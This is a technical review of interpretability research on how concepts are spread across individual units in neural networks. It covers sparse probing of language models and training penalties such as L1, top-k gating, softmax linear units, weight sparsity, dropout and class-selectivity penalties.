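A probe for part-of-speech tags in BERT reached 95.86% accuracy with 400 of the 9,984 units, against 96.04% with all of them. If a loss of about two points was acceptable, 250 units were enough. Interjections and the word "to" needed few units, while plural proper nouns needed many. XLNet used fewer units per label than BERT but about the same number in total, because its labels shared fewer units.

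A probe with many inputs can memorise which tag goes with each word. Durrani and colleagues checked for this with selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy when every distinct word has a random label. For part-of-speech tags in BERT, selectivity rose from 14.45 points with all units to 31.68 with the selected 400. The smaller set reduced memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy. But any probe with fewer weights can memorise less, so the rise doesn't show that those particular 400 units are special.

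Some of the apparent concentration may also come from how the penalties were tuned. The automated search for λ₁ and λ₂ used a score that rewarded both high overall accuracy and a large gap in masked accuracy between the top and bottom 20% of units. A large gap is therefore partly a result of the search. For BERT, part-of-speech accuracy was 90.16% with the top fifth of units and 16.86% with the bottom fifth.

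Retraining gave very different results. Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) found in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* that 5% of the units matched the full probe on part-of-speech and semantic tags, and 10% matched it on chunking. But in BERT the least salient 5% reached 94.9% on part-of-speech tags, against 96.0% for the most salient 5%. Matching the full probe with 5% of the units is therefore weak evidence that the concept is localised, because almost any 5% would come close to matching it.

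The gap widened when they fine-tuned the models on other language tasks. In XLNet, the top and bottom 5% of units scored 96.5% and 91.2% before fine-tuning, and 94.7% and 10.3% after fine-tuning on QNLI, a task that pairs questions with sentences that may answer them. BERT's bottom units never fell below 93.9%. Durrani and colleagues interpret the drops in XLNet and RoBERTa as a loss of redundancy, with linguistic information concentrating in lower layers. In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) probed RoBERTa for phrase structure and found little difference between top, bottom and random units. About 20 to 30% of the units matched the full set, whether they were top, bottom or random.

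All these counts can depend on the choice of coordinates. The units in the 2020 study were the outputs of whole transformer blocks, which have no privileged basis. Rotating the coordinates changes the L1 penalty but not the L2 penalty, so an elastic-net probe could need a different number of units after a rotation, while a ridge probe would make the same predictions. Joining the layers also adds near-duplicate units, since the residual stream carries earlier values forward.

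### Separating the ranking from the probe

Researchers commonly graded a ranking of units by the accuracy of the probe that had produced it. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object that accuracy also depends on the quality of the classifier, so it can be high when the units are badly chosen or low when they are well chosen. They add that a probe can detect information in the units that the model doesn't use.

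To test the first objection, Antverg and Belinkov swapped unit rankings between two probes. One was a linear probe, following Dalvi and colleagues. The other modeled activations as normally distributed and added, at each step, the unit that most improved its predictions. They also ranked units without a probe, by the difference in mean activation between labels, a method Gurnee and colleagues later used to preselect units. They tested each ranking in its normal and reversed order, along with a random ranking, on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in multilingual BERT.

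In almost half the cases the results were as expected, with every ranking better than random and random better than every reversed ranking. In the rest, the choice of probe could affect accuracy more than the choice of units. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe did with its own best units, and sometimes the opposite happened. With small sets of units, the linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian probe's ranking than with its own. The Gaussian probe had lower selectivity, which suggests that part of its accuracy came from memorisation.

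Testing the second objection required changing the model's activations. Zeroing units was uninformative because in most cases about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2 could be zeroed without affecting the output. Antverg and Belinkov then moved the selected units from one label's mean activation towards another's, for example from masculine towards feminine, with larger steps for higher-ranked units. A change was successful if the model produced the same word with a different value of the attribute. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the 50 units with the largest differences in means succeeded in 37% of predictions, while zeroing the same units never succeeded. The mean-difference ranking usually had the highest success rate and needed fewer units, though it was rarely the best for probing.

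This is good evidence that the easiest units to read are not always the most useful ones to change, but the comparison is biased toward the winning mean-difference ranking. That ranking selects the units whose mean activations differ most between the two labels, and the intervention changes each unit in proportion to that difference, so the changes are larger for the same number of units. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the linear ranking did about as well.

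Dalvi and Durrani later helped compare six ranking methods in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan et al., 2023). Fan and colleagues accept that probe accuracy is a poor way to grade a ranking. When they trained an unpenalised classifier on 30 units from BERT, accuracy was 95% with units chosen by ridge, 93% with lasso and 92% with the mean-difference ranking. Random units gave 81%, rising to 92% with 100 units.

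They instead combine the rankings into a consensus list by voting, and score each method by how much its top units overlap with that list. This assumes that units found by several methods are more likely to be informative.

| Ranking method | Agreement with the consensus in BERT |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.473 |
| Overlap between high activation and the concept | 0.365 |
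| Ridge | 0.362 |
| Gaussian probe | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 |

Ridge ranked first on accuracy but fifth of six in the vote. Fan and colleagues suggest that ridge selects correlated units that repeat the same information and may not be the most predictive, though this is hard to reconcile with ridge having the highest accuracy. The elastic net shared up to 64% of its top units with lasso and up to 66% with the mean-difference ranking, while ridge never shared more than 29% with any other method. Lasso and the elastic net also agreed less with the consensus in the last layer, where Fan and colleagues believe the units are more correlated.

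Voting across methods avoids evaluating a probe with a similar probe, but agreement between methods does not show that the model uses the units they select. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods can dominate the result, and three of their six methods are penalised linear probes. Also, if two units carry identical information, two methods can each correctly pick a different one, but the vote counts this as disagreement.

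### Language models since 2025

Recent studies have found even smaller sets of predictive units in newer models. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) describes lasso probes that detect ungrammatical sentences in OLMo and other open models. The researchers used lasso to select units from all layers, then trained a separate ridge probe on the selected units. A probe on about ten units, or 0.01% of the total, still worked well. Probes on random sets of units also performed better than chance, but the advantage of the selected units grew as the sets got smaller. These results are stronger evidence that the concept is spread unevenly across units than that it is confined to ten of them.

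Selecting units with one probe and evaluating them with another partly addresses Antverg and Belinkov's first objection. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) also checks stability by using a lasso probe to select from 9,216 units in each of 15 experimental conditions. It counts a unit as stable only if the probe selects it in at least 80% of the conditions. A fixed ridge probe then measures the effect of interventions.

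The set of units a sparse probe selects can be unstable in current models. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examines the claim that a few units in Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google, detect hallucinations. Of 22 units that L1 probes selected across three settings, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with other units. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave only moderately consistent results, and rankings from sparse and dense probes overlapped weakly. As in the two-unit example, the probe is accurate, but other units could have taken the place of the ones it selected. The study recommends checking correlation, resampling stability, agreement between sparse and dense rankings, intervention baselines and performance on other datasets before claiming to have located a concept.

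The second objection also still applies. *CRANE* (2026), a study of language-specific units in multilingual models, warns that probing can confuse a unit's selectivity for a concept with its importance to the model. Ablation offers more direct evidence of importance. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), zeroing the key units for verbs in Llama 3 changed the part of speech in 46.3% of cases, compared with 4.5% for random units. The figures were 59.2% and 4.1% for adjectives, and 22.3% and 4.9% for nouns. Llama 3 therefore depends more on these units than on random ones, although they may affect more than the part of speech.

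Another approach ranks units by their estimated effect on the output, without training a probe. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) estimates this effect from gradients, using one forward and one backward pass per prompt. The researchers compared the 40 highest-ranked units in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B with units that earlier work had linked to arithmetic. They recovered 17 of the 28 known units for addition, 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. The earlier work used a much more elaborate search for the directions that carry the calculation. The overlap therefore shows that two quite different methods identify many of the same units, although neither list is a ground truth.

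## Training penalties that concentrate a concept in few units

A constraint applied during training, unlike a penalty on a probe, changes the network itself, including which units represent each concept and how well the network performs. Four methods push concepts towards fewer units, but none directly limits the number of units per concept.

| Method | Rule during training | What the rule limits |
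|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty on activations | Add β times the sum of absolute activations to the task loss | Total activity per input |
| Top-k gate | Keep the k largest activations in absolute value and set the rest to zero | Active units per input |
| Softmax linear unit | Replace each xᵢ with xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ) | Size of activity spread over many units |
| Weight sparsity | After each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero | Connections between units |

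### L1 penalties and top-k gates

In the 16-unit layer, a concept whose vector has length 1 adds 1 to the total activity if it sits on one unit, 2 if it is spread equally over four, and 4 if it is spread equally over all sixteen. An L1 penalty therefore favours a single unit, provided the vector's length is fixed. Otherwise, training can lower the penalty without concentrating the concept, by shrinking the activations and enlarging the outgoing weights to compensate. Even if the outgoing weights all stay at 1, four units at 0.25 incur the same penalty as one unit at 1. An L1 penalty on activations favours concentration only when something limits the outgoing weights, such as a penalty on their squares.

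Rescaling activations does not avoid the limit set by a top-k gate, because halving every activation leaves the same units largest. With k = 4, a concept spread equally over sixteen units loses twelve of them, and its weighted sum falls from 1 to 0.25. But a concept on four units is unchanged when no other concept is present, so the gate does not favor using fewer than four.

### Does sparse activity separate concepts?

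Units can be sparsely active and still mix several concepts. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) argue that a sparsity penalty can even encourage mixing. For example, if two independent quantities are each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 and each has its own unit, the total absolute activity averages 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If one unit instead carries their sum and the other their difference, both divided by √2, the average falls to 0.94, so the mixed units incur a smaller L1 penalty. In simulations with six uniformly distributed factors, a sparsity penalty did not separate the factors across the range of strengths they tried.

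That result depends on the factors being present all the time. Suppose each concept is usually absent and takes the value 1 or −1 when present. If each is present on 10% of inputs, the average activity is 0.20 with separate units and 0.27 with mixed ones. The L1 penalty is lower with separate units whenever each concept is present on fewer than about 59% of inputs. Many concepts in language, such as "is French text", are much rarer than that, so the simulation is weak evidence against using L1 in language models.

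Another experiment by Whittington and colleagues supports this. In an autoencoder with ten hidden units, an L1 penalty did separate the data's six categories, which never occurred together. With too few units, however, two such categories may still share one, as in the example from Bricken and colleagues.

Whittington and colleagues propose a different pair of constraints. They require activations to be non-negative and penalise their squares (the "energy"). A non-negative unit needs a baseline high enough to keep its lowest value from falling below zero. A unit that carries 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂, where both factors range from −1 to 1, needs a baseline of 1.4, and so does a partner that carries 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂. Units that carry one factor each need a baseline of only 1. If the factors are uniformly distributed, the two units' average total energy is 4.59 when each mixes both factors and 2.67 when each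 carries one.

In general, the lowest energy for a given set of loadings is

(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|

where Mⱼₖ is the loading of factor k on unit j, a is the largest value a factor can take, σ² is each factor's variance and C is the layer's total variance, which is held constant. The sum runs over every unit and every ordered pair of different factors. It is zero only when no unit carries more than one factor, so separate units minimise the energy.

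The proof assumes independent factors with equal variances and symmetric ranges, and activations that are linear in those factors. A second theorem covers networks whose inputs are mixtures of the factors. It also requires the mixing to preserve right angles between factors and the read-out weights to have a fixed total size. The layer must also have at least as many units as factors, which excludes superposition.

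The second theorem requires the linearity assumption, which its published version omitted. A corrigendum gives a counterexample in which four non-negative units carry the positive and negative parts of two mixed quantities, (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2. Every unit depends on both factors, yet the energy is 2/3, half that of the best linear code with the same read-out size. Splitting the unmixed factors in the same way also gives an energy of 2/3, so the energy penalty does not favor either code. ReLU networks can easily represent such splits, so the evidence for these networks comes only from simulations.

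Those simulations are fairly encouraging. In shallow linear networks, only the models with all the constraints, including a penalty on squared weights, separated the factors. In deeper ReLU networks trained on non-linear data, early layers stayed mixed and later ones separated. Separation also depended on the task, as units in simulated navigation mixed location with objects when the objects stayed in the same places.

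Even where the energy penalty works, it limits the number of concepts per unit but not the number of units per concept. Whittington and colleagues point out that four copies of a unit, each at half the activity and read with half the weight, have the same energy as the original. Their measure of disentanglement deliberately does not penalise such copies. An L1 penalty would penalise them, because their total activity is twice that of the original unit. These experiments used synthetic data, images and navigation tasks, so they don't show how much either penalty would increase language-modelling loss.

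### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, built the pressure to concentrate a concept in single units into the activation function. They replaced the usual function in a transformer's MLP blocks with SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), which multiplies each value by its softmax weight. Since the softmax weights across the layer sum to 1, large values suppress small ones. In their example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0).

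The function also shrinks a concept more when the concept is spread across more units. The table shows three arrangements of a concept in the 16-unit layer, each with an initial length of 4 and zeros on the remaining units.

| Input to SoLU | Length after SoLU | Length after LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| One unit at 4 | 3.14 | 4 |
| Four units at 2 | 0.71 | 4 |
| Eight units at 1.41 | 0.40 | 4 |

Used alone, SoLU seemed to make units much easier to interpret, but it lowered performance a lot. The models performed like standard models 30–50% smaller, and the drop was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by following SoLU with a LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean activation and divides by the standard deviation. Across models of up to about 50 billion parameters, SoLU with LayerNorm performed like a standard model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size.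 In most cases the losses differed by at most 0.01 nats, out of a total of 1.6 to 3. Results on downstream tasks were also similar overall, although the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

The last column of the table shows the problem with this repair. LayerNorm gives its output the same length whatever the length of its input, so a concept that SoLU shrank because it was spread over eight units returns at full size. Elhage and colleagues show that the softmax denominator, through which each unit suppresses the others, cancels out completely:

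LayerNorm(x · softmax(x)) = LayerNorm(x · exp(x))

LayerNorm cancels the softmax denominator in SoLU, so later layers receive the same values they would without it. The denominator changes only the activations between SoLU and LayerNorm, which the researchers inspected. The constraint is therefore formally met in those activations, but a concept can still reach the next layer spread over many units.

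SoLU still favours concepts aligned with single units, because the exponential favours large values. Suppose one concept puts a value of 4 on one unit while another puts 2 on each of four other units. SoLU reduces the second concept's values from half of the first's to about 7%. LayerNorm then rescales both by the same factor, so it doesn't restore the original ratio. Elhage and colleagues suggest that concepts aligned with single units therefore dominate whenever they are present, and that spread-out concepts have a large effect only when no aligned concept is active.

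To test whether the units were easier to interpret, team members examined 60 units from each SoLU model and 60 from its standard counterpart, without knowing which was which. They spent one or two minutes on each unit and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of units were interpretable in the standard versions and about 60% in the SoLU versions. The gain was smaller in the 64-layer model, from 33% to 42%. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the standard and SoLU versions, so the activation function accounted for only part of the gain.

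This test could not detect the escape through LayerNorm, because it covered only strong activations and the spread-out concepts appear in weak ones. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a unit that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after LayerNorm than before it. He did not sort the examples blind, and he checked only one unit, but the algebra predicts this pattern. In a later note, Elhage and colleagues write that they have become more pessimistic about judging units by their strongest activations, especially when the training method favours clean strong activations.

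Performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out concepts and recovered when LayerNorm let them through, which suggests that performance depended on them. Elhage and colleagues treat this as circumstantial evidence for superposition, but part of the recovery may be due to better optimisation, which was their original reason for adding LayerNorm.

### Training with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited connections instead of activity. They trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code. After each optimiser step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all weights in use and gradually reduced the number, usually over the first half of training. A zeroed weight could become non-zero again if a later update made it large enough. In the sparsest models,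 about one weight in a thousand was non-zero.

Weight sparsity limits the spread of a concept indirectly. Ten units that read a concept from one coordinate of the residual stream need ten connections, but they need forty if the concept is spread over four coordinates. Weight sparsity also gives the residual stream preferred axes, which it lacks in an ordinary transformer. Rotating the stream would turn the sparse matrices around it into dense ones and break the constraint.

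Whittington and colleagues found that sparse weights did not separate factors either, but their inputs were fixed, dense mixtures of all the factors. With such inputs, a unit needs many weights to isolate one factor but only one weight to copy a mixed input. Gao and colleagues also trained the token embeddings and made them sparse, so the network did not have to undo a dense mixture.

To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the task loss at 0.15 with all other nodes frozen at their average activations. A node is a single unit, an attention channel, or a point where a block reads or writes one residual coordinate. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's at a comparable pretraining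 loss. Ablating only the nodes in a circuit severely harmed performance on the task, so those nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One MLP unit detects an opening quote of either kind, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head then copies the second unit's value to the position where the string must close. A circuit for counting nested brackets averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause errors. The full model made those errors, which is good evidence that the researchers had understood the mechanism.

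These results concern the size of a circuit for one task, which is different from the spread of a concept. The embedding of an open bracket, for example, writes to three residual coordinates. In harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Only some nodes had a single meaning across the whole training distribution.

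A smaller circuit can also carry more information in the size of its activations. In the bracket circuit, one coordinate represents several nesting depths by taking different values. Gao and colleagues tested how common this was by replacing every node in a circuit with a two-valued switch and measuring the task loss. Many circuits still worked. Among models with the same total number of weights, the switches generally worked better in those with more non-zero weights. The results were noisy, but they suggest that sparser weights make circuits smaller and their nodes harder to describe as simply on or off.

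The models also used a top-k gate, which usually kept a quarter of the activations at each node location. Some gating improved the trade-off between pretraining loss and circuit size, but too much made it worse. Gao and colleagues found that with sparse weights, more units could be active before they became polysemantic. These tests combined the gate with sparse weights, so they do not measure the effect of a gate alone.

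The drawbacks of sparse weights are much clearer. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero raised the pretraining loss. Making the models wider improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and use as a dense model of similar ability. This is partly because GPUs do most of their arithmetic on dense blocks of numbers and handle scattered non-zero weights inefficiently. Gao and colleagues conclude that such models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

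Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested one of these models without choosing tasks in advance. For a sample of non-zero weights in the MLP layers, they zeroed each weight, found the text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing that text. A rule passed if it applied to at most half of all positions, restoring the weight only at those positions recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only at the other positions recovered at most 25%.

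| Model | Passed on one new sample of text | Passed reliably across ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same architecture | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models widens under the stricter test, so it is unlikely to come from rules that happened to fit one sample. But even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights tested had no reliable short rule. The rules also describe when a weight matters, which is easier to establish than what the weight does. The two story models share an architecture, but that does not guarantee an equal loss, so this comparison shows the benefit of sparsity but not any increase in loss that comes with it.

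### Choosing which inputs get their own units

The methods above apply the same rule whatever the input means. *SAFR* (Chang, Deng and Chen, 2025) instead adds terms to the loss that encourage monosemantic representations for the tokens that matter most to a prediction and shared units for pairs of correlated tokens. A method called VMASK identifies the important tokens, and attention weights identify the correlated pairs.

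Chang and colleagues report better interpretability without a loss of predictive performance on two classification tasks. These are a much narrower test than language-modelling loss, since a classifier can discard most of the information a language model must keep. The method operates on individual tokens, but a concept such as "is a verb" covers thousands of them, so giving one important word its own unit could leave the broader concept spread over many units.

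## Training penalties that stop a concept resting on one unit

Unlike sparsity constraints, dispersion constraints push training towards spreading a concept across several units. Dropout is the best-known method with this effect, although researchers introduced it to reduce overfitting. Weight decay, a cap on any one unit's share of a concept, and a penalty on class selectivity can have a similar effect, but none of them requires the extra units to carry different evidence.

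### Why dropout spreads a concept

Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero during training. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, derived its effect on a linear model trained with squared error. Suppose the model predicts y with the weighted sum Σwᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is a unit's activation and wᵢ its weight. Dropout keeps each unit with probability q and divides the surviving activations by q, so that their average stays the same. Each term wᵢxᵢ then has the right mean but a variance of ((1 − q)/q)wᵢ²xᵢ². Because the units drop out independently, these variances add up, and the expected squared error is

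(y − Σwᵢxᵢ)² + ((1 − q)/q) Σwᵢ²xᵢ²

The first term is the ordinary error. The second is a penalty that depends on how the model divides the prediction among its units. Suppose four identical units each have an activation of 1 and their weights must add up to 1. With q = 0.5, the factor (1 − q)/q is 1. Putting all the weight on one unit gives a penalty of 1, while putting 0.25 on each of the four gives 4 × 0.0625, or 0.25.

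In the 16-unit layer, each unit's activation and its weight in the read-out both equal its loading, so wᵢxᵢ is the unit's share. The penalty is then proportional to Σpᵢ², the reciprocal of the participation ratio, so a long tail of small loadings does little to lower it. Rescaling doesn't lower it either, because halving an activation and doubling its outgoing weight leaves wᵢxᵢ unchanged. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) shows a similar invariance in deep networks when one layer's weights are multiplied by some factor and another's are divided by it.

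However, this derivation covers a single prediction, and a layer usually contributes to many. In *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018) studied linear networks with one hidden layer. Dropout's penalty in these networks is λΣ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖², where uᵢ and vᵢ are the weight vectors on either side of hidden unit i. They found that dropout tends to give all the hidden units weight vectors of equal length.

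The vectors can have equal lengths without every concept being spread out. Suppose the layer must pass on sixteen independent concepts that vary equally and matter equally. With one concept per unit, all the vectors have length 1 and the penalty is 16λ. Rotating the layer to spread every concept over sixteen units changes neither the lengths nor the penalty. Each concept's own read-out becomes less noisy, but dropping a unit now disturbs the other fifteen read-outs too. In a linear network, dropout therefore favours spreading when the layer has spare units or when some concepts matter more than others, but favours neither arrangement when equally important concepts already fill the layer.

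The dropout penalty is even less predictable in non-linear networks. According to *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, it can be negative in a deep network, depends on the labels as well as the inputs, and often does not rise steadily with the dropout rate.

### Weight decay

L2 weight decay adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. If it applies only to the read-out weights and the units are on a common scale, it favours an even split, as the dropout term does. Ridge probes divide weight between similar units for the same reason.

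Training usually penalises the incoming weights too, which removes the preference for copies. The contribution of a ReLU unit with one incoming weight a and one outgoing weight b depends on the product ab. For a contribution of 1, the penalty a² + b² is smallest when a = b = 1, where it equals 2. Four copies that contribute 0.25 each have the smallest penalty when a = b = 0.5, which gives 0.5 per copy and also 2 in total. The energy penalty of Whittington and colleagues was also unchanged by copying, for much the same reason. Dropout penalises the square of each contribution, so it favours the four copies.

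### A cap on the largest share

A more direct constraint caps each unit's share of the concept at a value c. Because the shares add up to 1, the concept needs at least 1/c units, so a cap of 25% requires at least four units. The participation ratio is also at least 1/c, because Σpᵢ² can't exceed cΣpᵢ = c.

One way to train with a cap c is to add the penalty Σ max(0, pᵢ − c)² to the loss. Its gradient acts on every unit above the cap, not only the largest. The table compares this penalty with dropout in the 16-unit layer.

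| Where the concept sits | Dropout term, q = 0.5 | Penalty for shares above 25% |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 1 | 0.56 |
| One unit with 90%, fifteen splitting the rest | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Four equal units | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sixteen equal units | 0.06 | 0 |

The cap has no further effect once the concept is spread equally across four units, while dropout continues to reward wider spreading. Neither limits the maximum number of units, so that requires a second constraint. The cap also requires labelled examples of the concept to estimate its loadings, whereas dropout needs no labels beyond those of the task.

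If the loadings come from activations, rescaling can satisfy the cap. In the lopsided case, dividing the dominant unit's activation by six and multiplying its outgoing weights by six leaves a ReLU network's output unchanged but lowers the unit's measured share from 90% to 20%, below the cap. Computing the shares from wᵢxᵢ instead would prevent this.

Srivastava and colleagues also used a max-norm constraint, which limits the length of each unit's incoming weight vector. This does not cap the share of a unit's input that comes from any one source, because a unit can stay within the limit while taking all its input from one other unit. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, test error was 1.62% with weight decay alone, 1.25% with dropout and weight decay, and 1.05% with dropout and max-norm. They report that dropout typically makes training two to three times longer, and they recommend making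 layers wider by a factor of at least 1/q.

### Meeting the constraint with copies

The easiest way to spread a concept is to duplicate the unit that carries it, as with the four yellow-detecting units in the banana example. The copies satisfy a 25% cap and cut the dropout term to a quarter of its original value, but the network still depends on the same evidence.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, predicted that networks would make only as many copies of information as the dropout rate used in training required. To test this, they trained small networks on MNIST with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, some with true labels and some with random ones. They then zeroed a growing fraction of the units in random order. Both kinds of network lost little training accuracy until that fraction reached the dropout rate used in training.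 Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster in the networks that had memorised random labels. Networks trained on true labels were about equally robust at all three dropout rates.

The result fits the copying account but does not establish it, because Morcos and colleagues measured accuracy, not whether the surviving units were copies. Zhang and Xu (2022) provide more direct evidence in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, where they found that the incoming weights of hidden units tend to cluster around a few directions under dropout. Units whose incoming weights point in the same direction respond to nearly the same thing, so much of the added spread may be redundancy.

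### Do networks need selective units?

Morcos and colleagues also asked whether the units that respond most clearly to one class are the ones a network depends on. They used three image classifiers: the small MNIST network, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. For each unit they computed the class selectivity index,

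(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its mean activation over all the other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. In a convolutional network, a unit here is a whole feature map, averaged over the image.

A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance. The rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from zeroing the unit was 0.095 on MNIST and −0.428 on CIFAR-10, where most of the negative correlation came from early layers. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, made the CIFAR-10 networks more robust to ablation and their units less selective. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, the five that generalised best were more robust to ablation than the five that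 generalised worst.

Overall accuracy can hide what a selective unit does. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) compared zeroing single units with removing random directions. Zeroing a unit reduced accuracy on particular classes more, although the difference in overall accuracy was small.

Ablation has a further limitation, because it removes a unit from a network that learned to rely on having it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training. They minimised

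cross-entropy − α × (mean selectivity)

where the mean runs over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that wide layers do not dominate. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The output layer was exempt, since its units have to distinguish classes.

They trained each of three convolutional networks with 20 random seeds at every setting. ResNet18 learned Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, while ResNet20 and a network similar to VGG16 learned CIFAR-10. The results for negative α were:

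| Network | Selectivity without the penalty | Selectivity with it | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | Rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | No change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16-like | 0.35 | about 0.07 | Fell by 0.5 points |
| VGG16-like | 0.35 | 0.03 | Fell by about 1 point |

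In ResNet18, accuracy was highest at α = −1 and fell below the unpenalised level only once mean selectivity had dropped to about 0.10. Penalising only the first three layers gave much of the same gain, while penalising only the last three raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point at best. In ResNet20, penalising the last three layers lowered accuracy. Class-selective units therefore seem less useful in early layers than in late ones. Moderate values of α could also slow training, with ResNet18 taking up to 51 epochs to reach 95% of its best accuracy instead of the usual 35 or so.

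Rewarding selectivity was much more harmful. Even the smallest reward tested significantly lowered ResNet18's accuracy, and at α = 5 accuracy was only about 25%. Some loss is expected when a layer has fewer units than classes, because it cannot give each class its own unit.

Leavitt and Morcos tested two other explanations for the loss of accuracy. The first was that many ResNet20 units had stopped responding to any input. Switching to leaky ReLU, an activation function that passes on a fraction of negative values, revived all the units but barely improved accuracy. The second was that units might have raised their index by responding to almost no images. But at α = 0.7, when ResNet20 had already lost 5 points of accuracy, most units still responded to more than 80% of images.

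Selectivity describes how one unit responds to many classes, so these experiments do not measure spread, which is the number of units that carry a concept. If eight duplicate units respond only to cats, each has a selectivity of 1, but "cat" has a spread of 8. A unit with a mean activation of 3 for cats and 2 for every other class has a selectivity of only 0.2, but it may be the only unit that distinguishes cats. The selectivity penalty is therefore an indirect dispersion constraint, because it discourages units that respond to only one class but sets no minimum number of units per class.

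### Had the selectivity moved off-axis?

A network could satisfy the selectivity penalty by rotating its activations, so that a combination of units still distinguishes cats but no individual unit does. It could also add a constant to every activation and subtract it in the next layer. For example, a unit with a mean activation of 1 for cats and 0 for everything else has a selectivity of 1. Adding 2 to its activation lowers that to 0.2 without removing any information. Leavitt and Morcos ran two checks for such solutions.

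One test compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of two sets of activations that correlate most strongly. The resulting distance is unaffected by rotations, added constants or any other invertible affine change. If the penalty had caused only such changes, a penalised network would be about as far from an unpenalised one as from another penalised network with a different seed. For each setting, the test compared the 190 possible pairs of penalised networks with 400 pairs of one penalised and one unpenalised network. The mixed pairs were further apart at every setting except α = −0.1 in ResNet18, and the gap grew as the penalty became stronger.

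This is good evidence that the penalty did more than rotate the activations, but it does not show what else changed. The distance would still rise if the network's class selectivity moved off-axis and something unrelated to class also changed.

In the other check, the researchers searched every layer of every network for a set of perpendicular axes that maximized mean selectivity. They chose the axes using validation images and measured selectivity on test images. Before computing the index, they shifted the values along each axis so that the lowest was zero, which also removes any constant the network had added. If the selectivity had only rotated away from single units, the search should have recovered it. Instead, the highest selectivity they found fell as the penalty became stronger, in both ResNet18 and ResNet20.

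Leavitt and Morcos call this figure an upper bound, but a numerical search can miss the best axes, so the true maximum may be higher. A few highly selective directions also barely change the mean over all axes. In a layer of 512 units, a single perfectly selective direction adds at most 0.002 to it. The axes must also be perpendicular, so the search cannot fully recover concepts in superposition, whose directions overlap. The check therefore makes a wholesale rotation unlikely, but some classes may still have kept a clear direction that doesn't line up with any single unit.

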